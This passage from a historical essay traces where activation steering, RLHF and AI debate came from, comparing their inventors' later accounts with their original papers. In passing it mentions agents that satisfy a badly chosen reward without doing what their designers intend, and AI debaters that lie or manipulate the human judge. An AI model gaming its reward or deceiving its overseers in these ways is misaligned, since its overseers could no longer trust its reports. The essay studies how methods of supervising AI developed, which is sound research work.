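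The team had planned to publish a review of its predictions. A brief search found no such review, and no later account in which the other members explain where the cheese vector came from.

### Earlier vectors and other routes

The researchers whom Turner overlooked in 2024 were Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. Their paper appeared in May 2022, a few months before Pope and Turner published their main statement of shard theory. They first searched, by gradient descent, for a vector $z$ that would make GPT-2 produce a given sentence when they added it to the model's activations. They then averaged the vectors for 100 positive restaurant reviews and for 100 negative ones, and used the difference to change a review's tone:

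$$z'=z+\lambda\,(\bar z_{\text{positive}}-\bar z_{\text{negative}}).$$

With $\lambda=1.5$, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". The researchers said that earlier successes in altering language models' hidden layers had led them to try this.

The idea of subtracting and adding vectors is older still. Turner and colleagues traced it to word vectors and image generators in their related work section.

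| Work | How the researchers got the vector | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, 2013 | Subtracted one word's vector from another's | Solved analogies |
| "Smile vector", 2016 | Subtracted the average code for unsmiling faces from that for smiling ones | Added it to the code from which a network generates a face |
| Subramani and colleagues, May 2022 | Searched for one vector per sentence, then subtracted averages | Added it to a language model's activations |
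| Cheese vector, January 2023 | Subtracted the activations of one run from another's | Subtracted it from a maze network's activations |
| Turner and colleagues, May 2023 | Subtracted the activations for one prompt from another's | Added it to a language model's activations |
| Kenneth Li and colleagues, June 2023 | Compared activations for true and false statements | Added it at selected points in a language model |

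Turner's team added a way to read the vector directly from two ordinary runs. This made the method much quicker to use, but it was a small change from what Subramani and colleagues had done. If Turner meant their work when he mentioned, on 9 March, some newly discovered research, he seems to have made this change without knowing about it. An idea that several people reach separately is less likely to depend on any one theory.

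The work of Li and colleagues is the best evidence that researchers could arrive at activation steering without shard theory. They wanted language models to answer truthfully, so they trained simple classifiers to find the parts of a model whose activations differed most between true and false statements, then shifted those activations toward the ones typical of true statements. Their preprint came out about three weeks after Turner's team published its GPT-2 results, so they could have borrowed the idea, but Turner and colleagues wrote that Li's group had developed its method independently. That statement deserves a good deal of trust because it went against the team's interest: Turner thought people were giving his team too little credit. Li had also done related work earlier, when he changed the activations of a network trained on the board game Othello and thereby changed the moves it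 predicted.

Turner and colleagues listed two more groups as having "followed" them, which shows only that those groups published later. In 2025, Wu and colleagues cited Turner's paper as one of seven on steering with fixed vectors and credited another group with the version that subtracts averages. They named the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent concepts as directions in their activations, as the basis for much of this research. Steering follows more directly from this hypothesis than from shard theory, because if concepts are directions, adding a direction should add the concept.

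Shard theory does not appear in the main text or references of the maze paper. This is weak evidence that the theory played no part, especially because the team said, when announcing its language-model paper in August 2023, that it had replaced the name "algebraic value editing" with "activation addition" because the old name was more theory-laden. Mini and colleagues also kept one of shard theory's main claims in different words, concluding that the network pursues "multiple context-dependent goals". Someone who read only the maze paper would therefore underestimate the theory's role in the project.

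### Turner's path and the method's

Turner's claim about himself is probably true of the project as a whole. He helped create the theory, recruited the team to work on it, and proposed an experiment to test it before they started. There is less reason to think the theory suggested the cheese vector, because he named another source at the time. Only his private notes from January 2023 could add much to this evidence, and only if he wrote down why he expected the subtraction to work.

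The method almost certainly didn't depend on shard theory. Subramani and colleagues had most of it before the theory's main statement appeared, and Li's group had a closely related method within weeks of Turner's results. Without Turner, the simplest version, which needs only two prompts, might have arrived some months later. The theory may still have influenced the method's history, since it seems to have led Turner to work on it, and later researchers used the version that he and his colleagues published.

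MATS makes a broader claim on the Team Shard page: "Shard theory has helped unlock a range of empirical insights, including steering vectors." Turner's 2023 statement was about what he himself would have tried, but an applicant reading the page could easily conclude that steering vectors came out of the theory. "Helped unlock" is vague enough to be true if the theory merely motivated one of the people involved. The page doesn't independently confirm Turner's account, because he is one of the stream's two mentors and the page exists to attract applicants, some of them to work on the theory. The evidence supports a narrower statement, that shard theory led one of the developers of steering vectors to the project in which he first tried one.

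## Human feedback and AI debate as their authors explained them then and later

Turner explained the origin of activation steering within months, and he spoke mostly for himself. RLHF and debate, a method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, each had several inventors. Some of them have described their work repeatedly, to different audiences, for most of a decade. A reader can check their accounts against one another and against the original papers.

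### Learning from short clips

Two years before Ziegler and colleagues applied RLHF to GPT-2, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind had tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked them to pick the better clip in each pair. The agent kept training while the reward model learned from these choices. The reward model treats the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

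$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards it predicts for the two clips, added up over their length. If $R_1$ is 3 and $R_2$ is 1, the probability is about 0.88. People make careless mistakes even in easy cases, so the researchers also assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random, which lowers the figure to about 0.84.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results were more mixed, and even with 5,500 comparisons the agent playing Qbert never got past the first level. Another simulated robot learned to do backflips, which nobody had written a reward for, from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

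Christiano and colleagues were open about what they had taken from others. They wrote that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour and colleagues, from 2012 and 2014, in which people compared an agent's whole runs instead of short clips. Their way of asking for comparisons closely followed a 2012 paper by Wilson and colleagues, who had never tested their method with real people. The formula above comes from a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Christiano's team named scale as its main contribution, since it had used human feedback to teach deep networks much more complex behaviour than anyone had taught that way before.

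In its introduction, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives a different reason for the work, which is that an agent maximising a badly chosen reward can satisfy the reward without doing what its designers want. The paper connects this problem with then-recent concerns about misaligned AI, citing Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

### Christiano's two threads

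When TIME asked Christiano in 2023 how RLHF had developed, he again separated the motive from the technique, describing two threads from before his time at OpenAI. He had been thinking for years about what a plausible solution to alignment would look like, and RLHF stood out as "a very early and natural step". Meanwhile, other people, especially in robotics, had been working on how to learn reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify. TIME condensed and edited the interview, so its wording is a poor guide to how closely he connected the two threads. But the 2017 paper has the same division, and he credited the robotics researchers while TIME was presenting him as one of RLHF's principal architects.

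He had written a longer account early that year in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a post on LessWrong. It begins with views he said he had held in 2015 and still held. The main one was that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people to evaluate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to do what they rate highly. He contrasted this with trying to formally define a utility function for humanity or properties such as low impact.

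Authors can easily think they held their current opinion earlier than they did, as Goethals and Reckman's students did after changing their minds about busing. Christiano's early views can be checked against the posts he published from the end of 2014 about "approval-directed" agents, which take whichever action they expect a human overseer to rate most highly. These posts are good evidence that he held the general view before he joined OpenAI in 2017, but that view doesn't specify whether people should give ratings or comparisons, or what they should judge. The 2017 paper attributes those choices to Akrour, Wilson and others.

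The approval-directed agent is also agent theory in the broad sense, because it is a general proposal about how an agent should choose. So when Christiano contrasted his approach with formal specification, he was contrasting two kinds of theory. His account supports the claim that informal theory gave him a reason to work on human feedback, but not the claim that RLHF grew out of attempts to formalise human values, which he presented as the alternative to his approach.

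In the 2023 post, Christiano also gave a motive that does not appear in the introduction of the 2017 paper. He wrote that he expected simple RLHF to run into serious difficulties, and that he worked on it partly to get people started on the fixes. The fix that interested him most was amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and giving those to AI assistants. This motive deserves some suspicion, because he was defending RLHF against people who thought it had done harm, and his defence is stronger if RLHF was meant only as a first step.

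Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and became the first author of the debate paper, has supported Christiano on this point. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that when he arrived, Christiano "was already writing down schemes" for breaking problems down in language. Both men also remember a failed attempt that summer, with Alec Radford, to apply RLHF to a language model. Irving spoke three years after Christiano's post and may have read it, but he was at OpenAI that summer, and neither man had much reason to invent a failed experiment.

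Christiano's post also says that he had considered using only synthetic feedback, where a program compares the clips according to the true reward, until his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to go straight to human judges. The paper reports both kinds of feedback, which fits his account, though the team would probably have wanted the synthetic version for comparison anyway. The better reason to believe him is that he gave Amodei credit for a decision that made the work more impressive, since the backflip depended on human judges.

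### AIXI and other proposed ancestors

Jan Leike, the second author, came from a much more formal kind of agent theory. He wrote his doctoral thesis on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it. Leike has described his career as a move from this theory to empirical work. Shane Legg, another of the six authors, had also been Hutter's student.

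The theory of AIXI doesn't address the problem that RLHF addresses, which weakens the claim that AIXI led to RLHF. AIXI receives its reward from outside, as a number. Christiano and colleagues needed a new method because, for many tasks, nobody can supply that number. Years of work on an agent that pursues its reward perfectly might well make a person worry about where the reward comes from, so AIXI could have influenced someone's motive for working on the problem. Christiano and colleagues don't mention AIXI in the paper's introduction, related work or description of the method, though they would have had little reason to in a machine-learning paper with a practical algorithm.

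Leike's description of his path can't settle the matter either. Researchers explaining why they left a theory behind will naturally dwell on what it couldn't do. Bohr and Darwin forgot or discounted abandoned ideas that had helped them.

People outside the team have proposed several other lines of descent.

| Who proposed it | Proposed ancestor | What the 2017 paper contains |
|---|---|---|
| Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023 | Preference-based reinforcement learning | The authors cite this work and say they follow it |
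| A 2025 textbook on RLHF | TAMER, which learns a reward from a trainer's ratings | The authors cite it and list the differences |
| A 2023 history of RLHF | Optimal control and the psychology of reinforcement | The authors use reinforcement learning, which descends from both |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Revealed preference theory in economics | They cite choice models from statistics and psychology |

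The line of descent in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) is the best supported, because the inventors drew it themselves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes TAMER as one of the first papers with a similar approach, and the 2017 paper as the primary reference. That claim is about similarity and chronology, so it would be true even if Christiano's team had never heard of TAMER.

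Revealed preference theory and RLHF both assume that people's choices show what they want. Casper and colleagues were writing about RLHF's limitations, so this shared assumption matters more for their purpose than how RLHF came to have it. If people's choices are a bad guide to what they value, RLHF has that problem too, whether or not any of its inventors had read any economics.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) says that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, which works out a reward function from an agent's behaviour and is closely related to learning a reward model. That may be true of later papers, but Christiano and colleagues discussed the method. They said that it suits tasks people can demonstrate, and that people cannot easily demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a non-human body. They had considered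 the older method and explained why they needed something else, a kind of influence that someone would miss by looking only at which methods later papers use.

### Would RLHF have come anyway?

Christiano published his 2023 post about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. A commenter argued that RLHF accounted for most of ChatGPT's success, and that the chatbot had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have. The commenter also recalled people defending their work on RLHF in earlier conversations by saying that it might well not happen without them. As the commenter remembered it, Christiano had thought RLHF was unlikely to matter so much commercially. The commenter added, "I might also be misremembering the details", and suggested looking through their old comments.

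Christiano replied that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later" and that he had never thought otherwise. He wrote that doing it early was valuable because people could then start on the next problem.

These statements conflict less than they seem to. The commenter had attributed the claim about necessity to a group of people, and a different claim to Christiano. Christiano's reply also allows that his team made some difference, since he thought RLHF would have come later without them. Someone who said in 2019 that the work would not otherwise happen could have meant that it would not happen for some years, and still have believed that it was bound to happen eventually. The old comments might show who said what, but the people in these conversations may never have said how long they meant.

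The 2017 paper contains some evidence for Christiano's side. The authors wrote that their work was part of a recent trend of scaling reward learning up to large deep learning systems, and gave inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning as examples. They wrote this before anyone blamed them for ChatGPT, and it made their contribution sound less surprising. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, other researchers extended TAMER with neural networks just a year after the 2017 paper.

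Christiano's own post also contains evidence for the other side. He recalled that before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI systems on expensive human evaluations. If so, they were unlikely to try it soon. The commenter also said that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. This overlooked DeepMind, but Irving had moved there and continued similar work, as he told a podcast in 2022. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done RLHF or something equally good. The commenter replied that Schulman cared about safety too, so he was hardly an independent case.

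How soon someone else would have developed RLHF probably depends on which achievement the term refers to. Somebody would very likely have trained a deep network to play games from human comparisons within a few years, because the basic approach was already published and research on other kinds of reward learning was heading in the same direction. It is harder to say how soon anyone else would have applied the method to language models, since most of the people who did so early on had worked together.

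If RLHF was coming anyway, its inventors deserve less credit and less blame for what it made possible. Suppose, as an invented example, that another group would have produced it three years later. Christiano's team would then be responsible for the benefits and harm of those three years, but not for anything after that.

This makes it hard to tell whether the claim goes against the speaker's interest. Bahdanau made a similar claim about attention when nobody was accusing him of anything, but Christiano was answering an accusation. In his post, Christiano said that others would likely have developed RLHF when he discussed the harm, but not when he listed the benefits.

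In the comments, he applied it to the benefits as well. He found it most compelling, as an argument against his work, that the techniques meant to follow RLHF had mostly not worked on models of GPT-3's size, so people who cared about safety could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on something different. He said he had expected debate and similar methods to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. This admission is more persuasive than his claim of inevitability because it weakened the case he wrote the post to make.

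Christiano and the commenter ended up closer on the size of the harm than they began. Once the commenter explained that the $10 billion was out of a total of $200–500 billion invested in AI, Christiano said he could probably agree. He guessed that OpenAI would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks if it had not released ChatGPT, and the commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano made a separate "wild" guess of a few days for his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020.

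### Debate and the complexity classes

RLHF works only if people can recognise good behaviour. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to supervise AI systems on questions where people can't do this. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and training rewards winning. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie.

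Most of the paper's theoretical argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. The authors replaced the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. They asked which questions this judge could settle after hearing from debaters with unlimited computing power.

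| Statements the judge hears | Formula | Questions the judge can settle | Similar kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $H(q)$ | P: a fast algorithm can find the answer | Supervised learning |
| One | $\exists x\,H(q,x)$ | NP: a fast algorithm can check a solution | Reinforcement learning |
| Two | $\exists x\,\forall y\,H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2$P: some claim survives every reply | Games with two rounds |
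| A number that grows polynomially with the question | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE: an algorithm can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Longer games |

One of their examples shows how a weak judge can settle a very large question. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are up to about a million. She must also state how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong, and Bob says which. She then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime, so Alice's best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

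Irving and colleagues called these arguments "analogies only". The proof of their PSPACE theorem is two sentences long because the theorem restates a textbook result. They also reported a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network, could see only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when debaters chose the pixels.

Irving and colleagues also compared debate with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. A novice can't tell whether its move is good, but can watch it play both sides to the end and count the score. They described this as debate with the rules of Go as the judge. They also devoted a section to comparing debate with amplification. The introduction and the theoretical argument explain why debate might work, but not which of these ideas came to mind first.

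### Irving's route to debate

Irving answered that question ten months later on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). The host asked whether debate had other technical motivations, and Irving volunteered how he had arrived at the idea. He had been thinking about amplification and talking with Christiano, and he worried that breaking every question into parts would be so inefficient that less safe methods would win.

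He had also been thinking about how people could judge answers they didn't understand. A second module could explain the answers, but people might not understand the explanations either, so they would need another module to explain those, and so on. He thought this ridiculous. Then AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, did extremely well at Go with an explicit search of possible moves, and the idea "snapped into focus". If the first module looked for flaws in the answer and the next looked for flaws in the flaws, the series of modules became a game with a winner and a loser, which machine learning was good at.

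Irving does not mention complexity theory in this story, although he was comfortable with the subject. Earlier in the podcast he had described a practice debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. The omission suggests that he did not get the idea from complexity classes. Someone who had started from them would have known that the endless series has a natural limit in PSPACE, and would have had less reason to find it ridiculous. Christiano, whose doctorate was in learning theory, might have told the story differently.

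Part of the story appears in the 2018 paper. In the introduction, Irving and colleagues imagined a system that points out flaws in answers, then flaws in those flaws, with debate as the limit. This is the same series of modules, described less personally, so Irving didn't invent this part for the podcast. But the comparison with complexity classes appears in the same passage, so the paper can't show that the series came first.

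AlphaGo's influence is harder to date. Irving said he was impressed that it searched through moves during training to improve the signal it learned from. The original AlphaGo, which became famous in early 2016, used such a search only when it played. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in October 2017, also used it in training. That date fits well if Irving was working on amplification after he joined OpenAI that summer. But in his 2023 post, Christiano wrote that Irving was already excited about "going beyond" RLHF with debate when he arrived, which would put the idea before AlphaGo Zero.

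Either man could be slightly wrong. Christiano may have compressed a year of Irving's interests into one sentence. Irving may have had the idea after the first AlphaGo and later added a detail from its successor. Irving could also have known about amplification before he joined, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Christiano co-wrote, thanked him in 2016. The order would matter to a historian because a program Irving read about after thinking of debate could have made him more confident in the idea but could not have given it to him.

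### What changed in later accounts

In 2021, Beth Barnes gave a short version of debate's origin on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Asked whether Christiano had come up with debate, she said that he had come up with amplification and had worked with Irving, "who came up with debate". After Irving hired her at OpenAI, she had run experiments in which people played the debaters, so she knew the method well, but her account of who invented it probably came from the inventors. She explained debate as a different way to use the tree of questions that amplification creates. Amplification imitates every part of the tree, while debaters follow a single path down it to a point that a person can check. Irving had described the relationship in much the same way in 2019.

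A year later, on the same podcast (AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*), Irving defined debate much more broadly. In the most general sense, he said, it is just the idea of models that critique themselves. He also said that the original design, in which the judge only listens, was obviously wrong because people need to ask questions. This may have been less obvious in 2018, though by 2019 he was already mentioning versions in which the judge takes part.

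The broader definition affects any claim about origins because self-criticism has many possible sources, while a zero-sum game between two copies of a model, with a theorem about PSPACE, has few. Several groups would surely have tried self-criticism without Irving. When a later method is described as a kind of debate, readers should check which definition is meant before crediting amplification or AlphaGo with having led to it.

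The 80,000 Hours interview came four years after that, and its host, Reed, gives the recording date as 29 June 2026. Reed had asked when Irving realised that reinforcement learning and language models together would lead to superintelligence, not how he thought of debate, but Irving still named Christiano's schemes and AlphaGo. He called AlphaGo "maybe the critical thing", because people had assumed that explicit reasoning would be too slow, yet AlphaGo reasoned explicitly and beat everyone. He said it gave them "some emotional licence" to write alignment algorithms of that kind.

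Irving's 2026 account repeats the worry about efficiency from 2019 but leaves out the step from explanations to flaws and from flaws to a game. That step was the most specific part of the earlier story and the only part particular to debate. Perhaps he left it out because Reed hadn't asked about it. Still, the broader version is natural for him to remember in 2026, after companies had spent years making language models much more capable by training them to reason step by step. The 2019 account is better evidence of how he arrived at debate, since he gave it sooner and in more detail.

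Elsewhere in the same interview, Irving expressed a view of memory similar to Nisbett and Wilson's. He remembers seeing a branch on a hike and then ducking under it, but he thinks a set of reflexes fired in some order and the brain "stitches together some fake narrative" afterwards. He added that much of this narrative is not very inaccurate. He was talking about consciousness, and he didn't apply the idea to his recollections of OpenAI.

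Meanwhile, he continued to use complexity theory in his technical work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which he co-wrote, presents new results about debates in which the honest side has limited computing power as "a justification" for training models this way. In slides for a machine-learning conference in 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras summarised the 2018 paper under the words "Motivation from computational complexity theory".

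Slides that carry Irving's name give complexity theory as the motivation for debate, but the origin story he told on the podcast leaves it out. The biochemists whom Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed similarly cited the evidence for their views in some accounts and the conversations that had persuaded them in others. In a talk that presents new theorems, "motivation" usually means a reason to take the method seriously, and in that sense the slides don't contradict the podcast. But someone who read the slides as history would conclude that a formal theory had produced debate, while the only detailed account by Irving, its first author, credits an informal proposal, a colleague and a program that played Go.

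### A remark about 2015

One early comment complicates the division of credit that Barnes described. In *AI Safety via Debate*, a forum post of 5 May 2018, ESRogs (2018) linked to the new paper, and some of the paper's authors answered questions there. One commenter, apparently Christiano, replied that training might never reach errors buried deep in an amplification tree, but that a debater who wants to win could steer the discussion towards them. He added in brackets: "This was my main argument in favor of debates in 2015."

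If that is right, Christiano was arguing for some form of debate about two years before Irving joined OpenAI. The remark is a recollection, but of something only three years earlier, and he made it in passing while explaining a technical point. It would have brought him a little credit for having the idea first, but he did not press the claim. In his 2023 post he associated debate with Irving, who is the paper's first author.

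Christiano may have thought of debate as a way to find errors in amplification, and Irving may have turned it into a game that a model learns by playing against itself. Or Irving may have first heard of debate from Christiano in one of the conversations he mentioned in 2019, worked on it for months, and come to remember it as his own idea. Stark and Perfect found that people who improve someone else's idea often make that mistake. Nothing in either man's account shows that this happened, and Irving has always named Christiano as a source.

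The discussion in *AI Safety via Debate* also shows why readers can't tell from the paper who thought what. Another participant asked whether a hopeful passage about manipulative debaters reflected Christiano's opinion, since he had sounded more doubtful in the comments. Christiano answered that the language was a compromise, though not far from his view. The emphasis on complexity theory could also be a compromise.

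A short search found no public draft, note or message about debate from before May 2018, and no text of the 2015 argument. The search could have missed an old blog post or comment, and Christiano was publishing regularly by 2015, so the argument may well survive. If it describes two systems competing before a judge, the basic game is older than AlphaGo, and Irving's story explains how he came to believe in the game and how he thought of training systems to play it. If the argument describes only a better way to search for errors, Irving's story could be right as he told it.
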